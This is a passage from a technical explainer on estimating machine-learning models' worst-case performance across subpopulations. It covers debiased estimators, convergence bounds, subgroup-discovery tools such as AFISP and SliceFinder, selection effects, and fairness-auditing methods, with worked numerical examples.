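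For a worst-case test, however, this method has the same weakness as a plug-in estimate. The generator interpolates between real cases, so if a model fails in an unusual way on a small group, the artificial cases may understate the failure. Van Breugel and colleagues measure uncertainty by comparing results from several generators, and they found that the resulting intervals usually contained the true value. But the generators are all trained on the same test set, so their results can be similar and still contain the same error. Artificial cases are therefore more useful for deciding where to collect real ones than for replacing them.

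### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The confidence interval relies on a central limit theorem. As the number of records grows, the error of the debiased estimate approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, with the standard error given above. Li and colleagues prove this under three main conditions:

1. The losses have limited variance, both overall and among people with the same Z.
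2. The largest error in the fitted risks, at any value of Z, shrinks faster than *n*^(−1/3), and so does the error in the cut-off.
3. The distribution of risk has a positive density at the cut-off. In other words, some people have risks just above and just below it, but no block of people has exactly that risk.

The second condition is the hard one to meet. The quantity *n*^(−1/3) is 0.1 for 1,000 records, 0.046 for 10,000 and 0.01 for a million. The condition concerns how fast the errors shrink as data accumulate, so a tester can't use these values as thresholds. It does allow the regression's error to shrink more slowly than the final estimate's error, which shrinks like *n*^(−1/2).

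Kallus proves a similar theorem for treatment effects that requires the fitting error to shrink only as fast as *n*^(−1/4). This is enough because the error left after the correction shrinks with the square of the error in the fitted risks (see the previous section), and the square of *n*^(−1/4) is *n*^(−1/2). Li and colleagues' proof requires more accurate fitted risks because it uses a looser limit on how many people end up on the wrong side of the cut-off.

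Whether a regression can learn this fast depends on the number of attributes. With *d* continuous attributes and a risk function that has *s* well-behaved derivatives, the best guaranteed rate for the largest error is *n*^(−*s*/(2*s*+*d*)), apart from logarithmic factors. Kallus's condition then requires *s* > *d*/2, and Li and colleagues' condition requires *s* > *d*. With ten attributes, the risk must have more than five or more than ten derivatives, respectively, which nobody can verify from a test set. The risk is easier to learn if it depends in a simple way on only a few of the attributes, such as through a linear function with few non-zero coefficients, a case Kallus mentions.

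According to Subbaswamy and colleagues, the consequences depend on how the conditions fail. If the regression approaches the true risks too slowly, the estimate may still converge on the right answer, but the confidence interval may be wrong. If the regression can't represent the true risks, the estimate converges on the wrong answer.

A central limit theorem only describes what happens as the data grow without limit. Li and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for any number of records, provided that losses can't exceed a known maximum. (Cross-entropy has no maximum, so they add a version for losses that are rarely extreme, which assumes that the regression can represent the true risks exactly.) For losses between 0 and 1, their bound based on the regression's complexity is

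error ≤ (C/α)(√*r* + √(*K* log(2/δ)/*n*)) + (2/α) × approximation error

*K* is the number of folds, and C is an unspecified constant. The approximation error is the distance between the true risks and the best regression of the chosen kind. *r* measures how flexible that kind of regression is, and is roughly (*v*/*n*) log(*n*/*v*) for a regression with *v* parameters. The bound holds in each fold with probability at least 1 − 3δ. A more flexible regression reduces the approximation error but increases *r*, and for a large neural network *r* is so large that the bound is meaningless.

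The bound is very loose even for a simple regression. With ten parameters, 10,000 records, two folds, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and every unspecified constant set to 1, the complexity term adds 1.1 to the bound and the sampling term adds 0.27. An estimated error rate can't be off by more than 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible estimation error.

Li and colleagues offer a second bound for complex regressions, which they call "dimension-free" because neither the number of attributes nor the complexity of the regression appears in it:

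error ≤ (2/α)(√excess + approximation error + C(2*K* log(2/δ)/*n*)^(1/4))

The excess is the regression's mean squared error in predicting losses on the held-out fold, minus the error of the best regression of its kind. Extra attributes matter only through their effect on how well the regression predicts.

Li and colleagues say that this result makes it possible to construct valid upper confidence bounds even with deep networks. With the same settings as before and C set to 1, the sampling term alone is

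20 × (4 × log(40)/10,000)^(1/4) = 3.9

This bound is nearly four times the largest possible error. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. It would fall below 1 at about 2.4 million records and reach 5 percentage points at about 380 billion. Setting C to 1 also understates the bound, since the proof gives a constant of at least 1.4. The stated probability that the bound holds is 1 − 3δ, or 85% here, but the proof in the appendix supports only 1 − 5δ, or 75%.

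The excess is also hard to calculate, because nobody knows the best regression of a given kind. Li and colleagues suggest replacing that regression's squared error with the smallest squared error any regression of that kind could have on the held-out fold. For a network flexible enough to reproduce every loss, the smallest error is zero, so the calculated excess would be the fitted regression's entire squared error. In the age example, even the true risk curve has a squared error of 0.11, because a person's loss is partly chance. That alone would add 20 × √0.11, or 6.6, to the bound.

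The dimension-free result therefore describes a rate at which the worst-case estimate converges if the regression does, however many attributes there are. It gives no usable confidence interval at any realistic sample size. A tester who wants an interval has to rely on the central limit theorem and then look for signs that its conditions have failed.

### The simulation

Li and colleagues checked convergence on simulated data, where they could calculate the true value. Each case had five independent, normally distributed inputs. They labeled each case +1 or −1 according to which side of a fixed, randomly chosen plane it fell on, then reversed the label for the 5% of cases with the highest values of the first input. The model under test was another randomly chosen plane. They scored it by hinge loss, which is zero for a correct answer with a wide enough margin and rises steadily as the answer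 gets worse.

They used only the first input as Z and set α to 0.3. The true worst-case loss was 0.647. They drew 40 samples at each size, starting at 1,000 cases and doubling up to 256,000. For each sample, they fitted boosted trees, a flexible kind of regression, to one half and estimated the worst-case loss on the other. The average estimate moved towards 0.647 as the samples grew.

This result is reassuring, but the test was easy. With a single attribute, the regression has little chance of missing the high-risk region, and the 5% with reversed labels are only a sixth of the size of the subpopulation. The simulation also used the plug-in estimator, so it doesn't test the correction. Li and colleagues didn't report how often a 95% interval contained the true value. *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* (2026), which deals with debiased estimates more generally, uses simulations with a known treatment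 effect to measure how often the intervals contain that effect and how wide they have to be. A similar test for W_α, with ten or twenty attributes and a few thousand records, would be more informative for a tester than another proof of convergence.

### When the regression misses the worst group

As the previous section showed, a straight line fitted to the age example is flat and gives an estimate of 13.3% at α = 0.1, less than half the true worst case of 27.6%. More data makes the tester more confident in this wrong figure, because the 95% interval narrows from about 7–20% with 1,000 records to about 11–15% with 10,000.

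In a real sample the line would never be exactly flat. Any upward tilt would select the oldest tenth and any downward tilt the youngest tenth. The true error rate in both groups is only 5.3%, so the debiased estimate would be well below the overall average. W_α can never be lower than the average loss, so an estimate clearly below that average shows that the regression has failed. An estimate close to the average could mean either that the regression has failed or that the model performs equally well for everyone.

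The lower end of the confidence interval is more reliable than the upper end. A poor regression can only lower the expected estimate, so the lower end remains valid even if the regression is wrong, as long as the selection didn't use the losses in the fold. In the interval from 20% to 38%, the 20% is therefore fairly secure, but the 38% is an upper limit only if the regression selects nearly the right people.

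*Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* notes that the ordinary interval requires the remaining bias to be negligible. When it may not be, the paper recommends reporting the interval for a range of assumed errors. Here, only the upper end of the interval needs to be extended. If the regression might understate the worst case by 5 points, the interval becomes 20% to 43%.

The most direct check for over-smoothing is to fit several kinds of regression, such as a linear model, boosted trees and a method that averages nearby cases, and compare their worst-case estimates. In the age example, the linear model would give a far lower figure than the other two. A tester who compared only how well the models predict losses could miss the problem. Most of the variation in individual losses is chance, so even knowing the true risk curve would reduce the mean squared error by only 5%, from 0.116 to 0.110. A tester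 might reasonably ignore such a small difference and keep the simpler model, even though its worst-case estimate would be less than half of what it should be.

Taking the highest of the estimates creates the opposite problem. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) calls this the "winner's curse" in clinical trials, where researchers look for the subgroup that benefits most. If several subgroups tie for the largest true effect, the highest of their estimates is probably too high by chance. With five tied subgroups, an ordinary one-sided 95% bound is right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

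If five regressions each select a different group with a true error rate of 28%, and each estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points, the highest estimate would average about 33%. Real regressions select many of the same people, so the inflation is usually smaller. A tester can avoid it by choosing the regression on the fitting folds, or on a separate part of the data set aside for the choice, and using the final fold only once.

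The tester can also plot fitted risks against observed losses. To do this, the tester sorts the held-out records by fitted risk, divides them into bands, and compares the average fitted risk with the average loss in each band, especially in the selected group. The gap in the selected group is the correction. If observed losses there are well below the fitted risks, the regression has probably fitted noise, and the debiased estimate is likely to be too low. If they are well above, the regression has pulled its predictions too far towards the average. The correction fixes this if the ranking is right, but the smoothing may also have kept other people who belong in the group from being selected. In the example, the gap of 5 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

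This plot can't detect every failure. The flat line passes because its fitted risk of 13.3% matches the average loss of the random tenth it selects. To catch this, the tester also has to compare fitted and observed losses across each attribute. Across five equal age groups, the flat line's fitted risk is 13.3% in every group, but the observed error rates would be about 6%, 14%, 25%, 14% and 6%. With 200 people in each group, the gap in the middle group is about four standard errors. Errors that depend on a combination of attributes may not appear in plots of single attributes, so pairs are worth checking too.

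Li and colleagues found signs of over-smoothing in their own work on satellite images. For one standard image-recognition network, they compared histograms of the individual losses and the fitted risks. The highest fitted risks were far below the largest losses, and they concluded that simple estimates of conditional risk may consistently be too low. The shortfall was worse for the standard networks than for the CLIP-based model in the comparison. They considered this fortunate because it meant their results understated the CLIP-based model's advantage.

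As they acknowledge, the two histograms are not directly comparable, because fitted risks are averages and vary less than individual losses even when the fit is perfect. In the age example, losses are 0 or 1 while true risks range only from 5% to 30%. A shortfall in the histogram is therefore a reason to make the banded comparison, which sets averages against averages, but it doesn't prove that the regression has missed anything.

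### Ties between people with the same attributes

Ties violate the theorems' condition about density at the cut-off. In the example with groups A to D, they made the correction at α = 0.1 count everyone in group B instead of a third of them. A tester can easily spot the problem in the output because the number of selected records is far from α*n*. With 1,000 records, about 200 would be selected instead of the expected 100 or so, whereas chance variation in the cut-off would change the count by only about ten.

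Kallus argues that discrete values cause trouble at only a finite number of subpopulation sizes, those at which the cut-off falls exactly between two groups. For groups A to D, these sizes are 5%, 20% and 50%. This holds for locating the cut-off when the risks are known. But the faulty correction occurred at 10%, which is not one of those sizes, so a tester who uses fitted risks cannot rely on avoiding them to prevent errors.

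Subbaswamy and colleagues add tiny random numbers to the fitted risks, which brings the number of people selected back to about 100. But even tiny random numbers add noise to the estimate, because which 50 of the 150 people in B are counted depends on the draw. With those 50 and all 50 people from A, the standard error is about 4.5 points. It falls to about 3.8 if the tester instead counts everyone in B with a weight of one third, which the definition of a subpopulation allows. Averaging over many random draws has nearly the same effect.

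### Problems with the test records

Both methods assume the records are independent draws from one population. Hospital data often violate this assumption because each record is a visit, and one person may visit several times. Photographs of the same building, or answers to slightly reworded versions of the same question, are also not independent.

Repeated records from the same person contain less information than the same number of independent records. If each person contributes *m* records whose losses have a correlation of ρ, the variance is about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large. If the fold of 1,000 records comes from 200 patients with five visits each and ρ is 0.5, the variance triples, the standard error rises from 4.6 to about 8 points, and the interval widens from 20–38% to roughly 13–45%.

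Dependence between records can also bias the estimate upward. If a patient has one visit in the fitting folds and another in the held-out fold, a flexible regression can use a rare combination of attributes to predict the held-out loss from that patient's other visit. The selection then depends partly on chance variation in each patient's own losses, and the expected estimate is no longer guaranteed not to exceed W_α. The tester should keep all of a patient's records in the same fold and calculate the standard error from whole patients, for instance by repeatedly resampling patients instead of visits. If the estimate drops noticeably when the folds keep patients together, the earlier figure depended on having the same patients in both sets.

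A second assumption is that nobody used the test records to build the model. Li and colleagues state this for training, but choosing between versions of a model on the test set also violates the assumption. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with a true worst case of 28%, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate on the same 1,000 records. If the estimates vary independently with a standard error of 4.5 points, the lowest will average about 20%. The real effect would be smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same people, but it always makes the model look better than it is.

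Li and colleagues' satellite study has this problem. They estimated worst-case losses on the same validation images they used to set the CLIP-based model's temperature and to decide how to combine its two component networks. The distortion is probably slight, because they adjusted only two numbers and aimed to match the rival models' average performance rather than minimise the worst-case loss.

A tester can't tell from the test set alone whether developers have reused it. The best protection is to keep a set of records that the developers never see and to log every evaluation on it. Failing that, a tester can collect a small batch of new records from the same source and compare the average loss on it with the average on the old test set. Estimating the average takes far fewer records than estimating the worst case. With an error rate of 13.3%, a tester can estimate the average to within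 about 2 percentage points from 1,000 records. If the average is clearly higher on the new batch, the old worst-case figure is probably too low. A similar average is weaker evidence that the old figure is sound, because tuning may have affected only a small group.

None of these checks can detect the last failure, which occurs when a kind of person or case is missing from the test set. The regression then has no losses from that group to learn from, and the standard error doesn't account for the gap. In the satellite data, Li and colleagues found that images of single-unit and multi-unit housing in Africa appeared in large numbers only in the later years. A tester could learn little about performance on those images from a worst-case estimate based on the earlier ones, however small they made α.

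Finding such gaps requires information from outside the test set. A tester can list the kinds of case the model will be used on and count how many of each are in the test set. A smaller α can cover a kind that is rarer in the test set than in use, but no α can cover a kind that is missing from the test set.

If the tester has records from where the model will be used, even unlabeled ones, a classifier can help find gaps in the test set that nobody thought to list. The tester trains it to distinguish these new records from the test records using only Z. New records that it identifies with near certainty have few or no counterparts in the test set, so the tester needs to collect and label similar cases before a worst-case figure can cover them.

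## Finding and testing the groups behind the worst case

A tester may know that a model has a worst-case error rate of 29% on some tenth of the population without knowing who those people are. The estimation procedure lists the test records with the highest fitted risks, but a developer who wants to fix the model, or a hospital that wants to use it cautiously, needs a description of the people on that list. The worst subset is hard to describe because it is usually a mixture of different groups, and a tester who searches through thousands of possible descriptions will always find some group with a bad score, even if only by chance.

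### From the worst subset to a list of groups

AFISP, the procedure that Subbaswamy and colleagues developed with researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, turns the worst subset into short descriptions such as "patients with sepsis and anaemia". It has five steps:

1. The tester estimates each patient's expected loss from the chosen attributes, picks out the worst share α for a range of sizes, and plots the model's performance on each subset against its size. This plot is the stability curve.
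2. The tester sets a minimum acceptable performance and takes the largest subset that falls below it.
3. A rule-learning program called SIRUS learns to distinguish members of that subset from everyone else. It grows many decision trees and keeps the combinations of attributes that recur in enough of them, so that a slightly different sample would give similar rules.
4. The tester measures the model's performance in each group that a rule describes, and keeps the groups that are significantly below the minimum after a Holm–Bonferroni correction.
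5. The tester discards groups whose average expected loss is less than 0.4 standard deviations higher than the comparison average. In a large data set, even trivial gaps can be statistically significant, and this effect-size filter removes them.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *k* groups, the smallest must be below 0.05/*k*, the next below 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on until one fails. If the tester fixed the groups in advance, the chance of any false finding is at most 5%.

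The case study used the patient-deterioration model mentioned earlier, with its AUROC of 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. The developers trained it on records from one hospital and tested it on 60,998 stays at five. SIRUS could combine up to three of the 91 features. A simpler baseline model had an AUROC of 0.944, which served as the minimum, and the worst tenth of patients fell below it. From that tenth, AFISP produced 13 groups, including these:

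| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Acute respiratory failure, no bronchitis | 1,095 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
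| Nonspecific lung disease, no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

The 13 groups overlap heavily, so they reflect a few underlying problems. Eight of the groups involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, and the two respiratory-failure groups in the table differ by only 42 patients.

The rules also describe the worst subset only approximately. At one setting, they matched 80% of its members and about 14% of everyone else. Since the worst subset is a tenth of the data, only about 39% of the patients matched would belong to it.

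But a developer can act on a description. Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with more records from the group with anaemia and lung disease. With 2,000 such records, the group's AUROC rose to about the level of many other groups on the list, and the AUROC for all patients also improved.

The stability curve can reveal a problem even when no short rule describes the affected group. For example, a rule with three conditions can't capture a group whose membership depends on a weighted sum of twenty measurements. If the model performed poorly on that group, the curve would still fall steeply at small subpopulation sizes.

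### Comparison with an exhaustive search

SliceFinder, an older program, checks combinations of attributes directly, without first finding the worst subset. Subbaswamy and colleagues ran it on the same data with up to two features per group. It searched 34,716 combinations and returned 748 with poor performance, many of them containing largely the same patients. They report that these included all 13 of AFISP's groups. This can't be quite right, because they had set SliceFinder to ignore groups with fewer than 400 patients, and two of AFISP's groups have 306 and 310.

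Nobody knows the full list of badly served groups in real hospital data, so Subbaswamy and colleagues also planted such a group in simulated data. They generated ten yes-or-no features, used two of them to define a group containing a quarter of the data, and flipped each label in that group with probability one half. They ran 50 repetitions and report success rates of 94.6% for SliceFinder and 83.4% for AFISP, with a p-value of 0.073 for the difference.

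Success rates from 50 runs should be multiples of 2%, and these are not. They match the midpoints of Wilson intervals for 49 and 43 successes, so the actual rates were probably 98% and 86%. The same test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.03, while Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives 0.06. SliceFinder was probably better at finding the planted group, which was large and simple.

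AFISP's advantage is speed. The number of possible two-feature groups grows from 1,200 with 25 yes-or-no features to about 50 million with 5,000. In a timing experiment over that range, SliceFinder's running time grew much faster than AFISP's, and allowing three features per group would have widened the difference. A tester with a few dozen attributes can run the exhaustive search in a reasonable time, but will then have to read through hundreds of overlapping groups.

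### The worst of many noisy scores

Both programs look for groups with bad scores, and a group's score is partly luck. Suppose that a model has an error rate of exactly 10% for everyone. A tester measures it in many separate groups and reports the highest figure. On average, that figure will be approximately:

| Number of groups | 100 people in each | 400 people in each | 1,600 people in each |
|---|---|---|---|
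| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 12.3% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 17.5% | 13.8% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 19.7% | 14.9% | 12.4% |

If a model's true error rate is 10% in every group, a tester who checks 1,000 groups of 100 people will typically find that the worst group has a measured error rate of about 20%. Measuring that group again on new people would give 10% on average. The exaggeration is smaller when groups overlap, because their measured rates rise and fall together. When groups differ in size, the smallest tend to rank worst because their measured rates vary most.

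*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) gives a real example of the last point. The study examined 158 groups of intensive-care patients, chosen in advance, to find where two models that predict death differed most in performance. Heart patients aged 80 or over scored highest on the study's vulnerability index, but the group was too small to support a conclusion. Heart patients of all ages scored about a third lower, and theirs was the only clear result based on enough data.

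Searching also invalidates ordinary p-values, which assume that the tester chose the group before seeing its score. In the table, the worst of 1,000 groups of 400 people has an error rate of 14.9%. Testing that group alone against the true rate of 10% gives a p-value of about 0.0006. If the search reports 13 groups and the tester corrects for 13 comparisons, the p-value is 0.008, which still looks convincing. Correcting for all 1,000 groups raises it to 0.6.

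AFISP learns its rules from the evaluation data and tests them on the same data. Its Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts only for the rules that SIRUS returned, not the far larger number it could have returned. The p-values are therefore too small.

This hardly matters for the worst groups. Judging by their confidence intervals, the seven with the lowest AUROCs are all more than five standard errors below the minimum of 0.944, and a gap of 4.7 standard errors would be enough to remain significant after correcting for all 34,716 two-feature combinations. The model almost certainly performs worse on these patients, although figures such as 0.81 probably overstate the gap a little.

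The results for the groups closest to the minimum are much less certain. For patients with lung disease and no infection, the interval runs from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes 0.944. An ordinary one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction. Yet Subbaswamy and colleagues report corrected p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 groups. This may be because their test treated its 100 AUROCs from resampled data as independent measurements, which would shrink the standard error by a factor of ten and make almost any gap significant.

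### Finding groups on one part of the data and testing them on another

The simplest remedy is to split the data, search for groups in one part, and test them in the other. The test data played no part in the search, so chance errors that made a group look bad in the search don't affect its test result. The tester then has to correct only for the number of groups tested, not the number searched. The debiased estimate of W_α applies the same principle by taking the ranking from other folds.

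In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden groups with different accuracy in a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They sorted 22,263 validation images into 15 clusters, using CLIP embeddings and the model's predictions. They assigned 22,281 separate test images to those clusters and compared each cluster with all the other images, applying a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters and differed significantly from the rest in 11 of them. Across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged only from 80% to 94%.

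The gaps are real, but the worst cluster doesn't identify a particular kind of patient. The model labelled almost every image in it as showing an enlarged heart, and about 61% of those patients had one. The 61% accuracy therefore mostly shows that the model's positive predictions are often wrong, which is still useful to know. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier paper by the same team (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues), reports a cluster of 738 skin lesions with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of them were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. Clustering on the model's predictions tends to produce such groups.

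Bissoto and colleagues noticed that many images in the second-worst X-ray cluster showed pacemakers. After they retrained the model to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers (the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the increase could be due to chance. Other clusters had no clear explanation. Two had similar recorded attributes but differed in accuracy by six percentage points.

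Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a split to answer a related question: when a model moves to a new setting, does its performance fall by more than a tolerable amount τ in any group above a minimum size? Their procedure, SHIFT, works as follows when the relationship between attributes and outcomes may have changed:

1. On one part of the data, the tester fits the expected loss for people with given attributes in the old setting, μ₀(Z), and in the new one, μ₁(Z).
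2. The candidate group is everyone for whom the fitted difference μ₁(Z) − μ₀(Z) is greater than τ.
3. On the rest of the data, the tester checks whether the average loss in that group really rose by more than τ, with a correction for errors in the fits like the one used for W_α.

A separate test covers changes in the mix of people. If either test finds a problem, SHIFT looks for a small set of variables that could explain it.

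In one case study, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts hospital readmission from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT singled out the number of emergency visits as the likely cause, which the average alone would not have shown. The researchers then found that the two hospitals' data recorded this number differently. After they corrected this, the test for changes in the mix of patients was no longer significant.

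SHIFT tests only the group it found, so it can miss problems in others. In a simulation with 8,000 records from each setting and a change confined to one group, it detected the problem in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two general-purpose tests for distribution shift. A significant result is therefore good evidence of a problem, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that every group is safe.

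Splitting also makes the test less precise. If a group has 300 patients and half the records go to the search, about 150 are left for the test, and the standard error rises by about 40%.

### Statements about every group at once

A tester can avoid splitting by making statements that hold for all the groups being considered at once. This requires a limit on what counts as a group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that no imperfect model can perform well on every possible group, because one of those groups is exactly the people it got wrong. They propose covering a large but structured class of groups, such as every combination of the recorded attributes.

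They illustrate the need for this with a program that approves only black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people. Checking each attribute separately reveals no disparity, although the program rejects every black woman and every white man.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of groups is. It is the size of the largest set of people from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Unbroken age ranges have a VC dimension of 2. For any two people of different ages, some range includes both, either one alone, or neither, but no range includes people aged 40 and 60 and leaves out someone aged 50. When the VC dimension is finite, a large enough test set gives reliable information about all the groups together, even if there are infinitely many.

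The subpopulations that W_α covers have no such limit when an attribute is continuous. If no two people in a test set have exactly the same age, one permitted subpopulation contains only the people the model got wrong, and all of them. Estimating W_α therefore depends on a regression that pools similar people.

Kearns and colleagues treat the search for the worst group in a class as a prediction problem. The tester trains a classifier to predict from people's attributes who will receive, say, a false positive. If it does better than chance, the people it picks out are a badly treated group. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses an exact solver that is guaranteed to find the worst intersection in the data if it runs to completion. This guarantee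 covers only the data at hand, so the intersection's score is still subject to the selection effect.

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, *g*, and require the result to stay below a limit:

*g* × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

The weighting makes the condition possible to check, because small groups have noisy rates. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that it also weakens those groups' protection. If γ is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points would give a weighted gap below 0.01. The rule can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time for one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects enough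 data on the group to raise its share to 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14 (Himmelreich and colleagues give 0.014), and the model may now fail the test although it has not changed.

W_α works better for groups larger than α, because the limit for all of them is W_α, whatever their size. Below α it has the same weakness, because the limit becomes W_α × α/*g*, which loosens as a group shrinks, just as γ/*g* does.

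Kearns and colleagues summarise a similar idea, multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently for models that output probabilities. In every group in the class, about 30% of the people who receive a prediction of 30% must have the outcome, and the same must hold for every other prediction. This protects groups from scores that are systematically too high or too low, but it doesn't limit the error rate. If 30% of a group have the outcome and the model predicts 30% for everyone in it, the model is perfectly calibrated for that group, but a decision based on the more likely outcome would still be wrong for 30% of its members.

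Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once. The tester resamples the test records many times with replacement. For each resample, the tester measures how far each group's score moved from its original value, adjusts for group size, and records the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the margin of error for every group, with wider margins for smaller groups. Because the margin already allows for the most extreme group, the tester can pick the group that seems worst after seeing the results and quote its bound without further correction.

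They tried this on a method for making prediction intervals that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals depended on one input between 0 and 5, and the groups were 1,275 ranges of that input. With 95% confidence, the intervals contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every range of length 2. A tester doesn't have to choose where to cut the continuous attribute, because the result covers all the cuts on a fine grid.

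Such broad coverage requires a lot of data. In a simulation that set a limit on the error in each range, the bounds confirmed only 43% of the ranges within the limit when there were 400 test records, and 74% when there were 1,600. With a stricter limit, the figures were 24% and 63%. The bounds were also slightly too optimistic in small samples, where bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held in 81% to 89% of trials.

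Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee for flagging problems than for ruling them out, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of flags that are false. With *k* groups and a 10% limit, the procedure finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × *i*/*k*, then flags the *i* groups with the smallest p-values. If there are infinitely many groups, they advise splitting the data and using one part to choose a finite list.

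They applied this to COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, and looked for groups whose false-positive rate was at least five percentage points above average. Earlier work had shown a high rate among Black defendants. They attributed much of that disparity to younger Black defendants, and they also flagged nearly every group of people under 25, whatever their race or sex.

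### Groups too small to test alone

No correction can create information about a group with five relevant cases. One response is to borrow information from similar groups through shrinkage, which Adu Bonsu uses as a secondary analysis. The tester replaces a group's raw score with a weighted average:

shrunken score = *w* × group's own score + (1 − *w*) × pooled score

where *w* = (variance between groups)/(variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's score). In the hospital audit from the first section, the model caught two of five deaths among Black women with "other" insurance, a sensitivity of 40%, against 80.5% for Black patients overall. The sampling variance is 0.4 × 0.6/5 = 0.048. If true sensitivities vary between such groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance between groups is 0.01, *w* is 0.17, and the shrunken sensitivity is about 74%.

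For a typical small group, 74% is a better guess than 40%, and shrinkage greatly reduces the selection effect because it shrinks the noisiest scores most. But if the model fails most of these women, a tester who relies on the 74% figure will miss it. Shrinkage is useful for ranking many groups but a poor basis for declaring one small group safe.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* instead chooses the test based on the group's size. If the group and everyone else each include at least 30 people with each outcome, the tester uses an ordinary large-sample test. Otherwise, the tester treats every possible rate as equally likely at first, updates on the observed counts, and flags the group if a 95% interval for the gap between the two rates excludes zero.

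This also shows when a group is too small for any result to count. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group in which it rejects everyone must have at least 35 people before the result counts as evidence of a higher rejection rate. With *n* rejections out of *n*, the lower end of the interval for the group's rejection rate is 0.025^(1/(*n* + 1)), which first exceeds 90% at *n* = 35.

However, the small-group test can raise too many false alarms when the overall rate is low, because its starting assumption pulls estimates towards 50%. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for everyone. The test would flag a group of ten with three errors, but three or more errors occur by chance in 7% of such groups, while the intended false-alarm rate for high error rates is 2.5%. An audit of hundreds of small groups would therefore need a stricter cut-off.

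*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns these intervals into a continuous score called the significant excess. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 4 to 20 has an excess of 4 points, while a gap of 25 points with an interval from −5 to 55 has none. Noisy gaps count as zero, so the score is useful for comparing models on the same groups. The paper then averages the excess over all groups, which can be misleading. If one of ten groups has an excess of 10 points and the rest have none, the average is 1 point. Adding 90 groups too small to show an excess lowers the average to 0.1, although the model serves the first group as badly as before.

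Sutariya and Petersen address the separate problem of what to compare each group with. Comparing every pair of groups requires so many tests that real differences may no longer be significant after correction. Their software, *meval*, therefore compares each group only with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. For instance, it compares women under 25 with men of 25 and over. To get a p-value, it repeatedly shuffles people between the two sides and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one, after allowing for the score's variability. It then applies a Holm–Bonferroni correction.

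This reduces the number of tests but makes the results harder to interpret. If a model performs badly on all young people, the comparison will show a gap for young women even though sex has no effect. The comparison group also shrinks quickly, to 1/32 of the data with five independent, evenly split attributes. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the scores, for the reasons given above.

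All these methods involve a decision about who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who considers a model fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who considers it unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. If the model is right 70% of the time for a group of 25 people, the optimist can't reject any claimed accuracy up to about 85%, while the pessimist will accept only a claim of 55% or less. With 2,500 people, the two figures are 71.5% and 68.5%. A group can therefore pass the optimist's test simply because it is small, whereas the pessimist's test gives the developer a reason to collect more data on it.

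### When to name the groups in advance

Named groups are the better choice when a law or a known harm identifies them. Cherian and Candès note that a court examining COMPAS would want to know about groups defined by legally protected attributes such as age, sex and ethnicity. A high error rate in some unspecified fifth of defendants would not answer the court's question. Himmelreich and colleagues mention discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing and against French people of North African descent in employment. A tester of a tenant-screening or hiring program should check those groups directly, even if their share of the population is far smaller than any α the test set can support.

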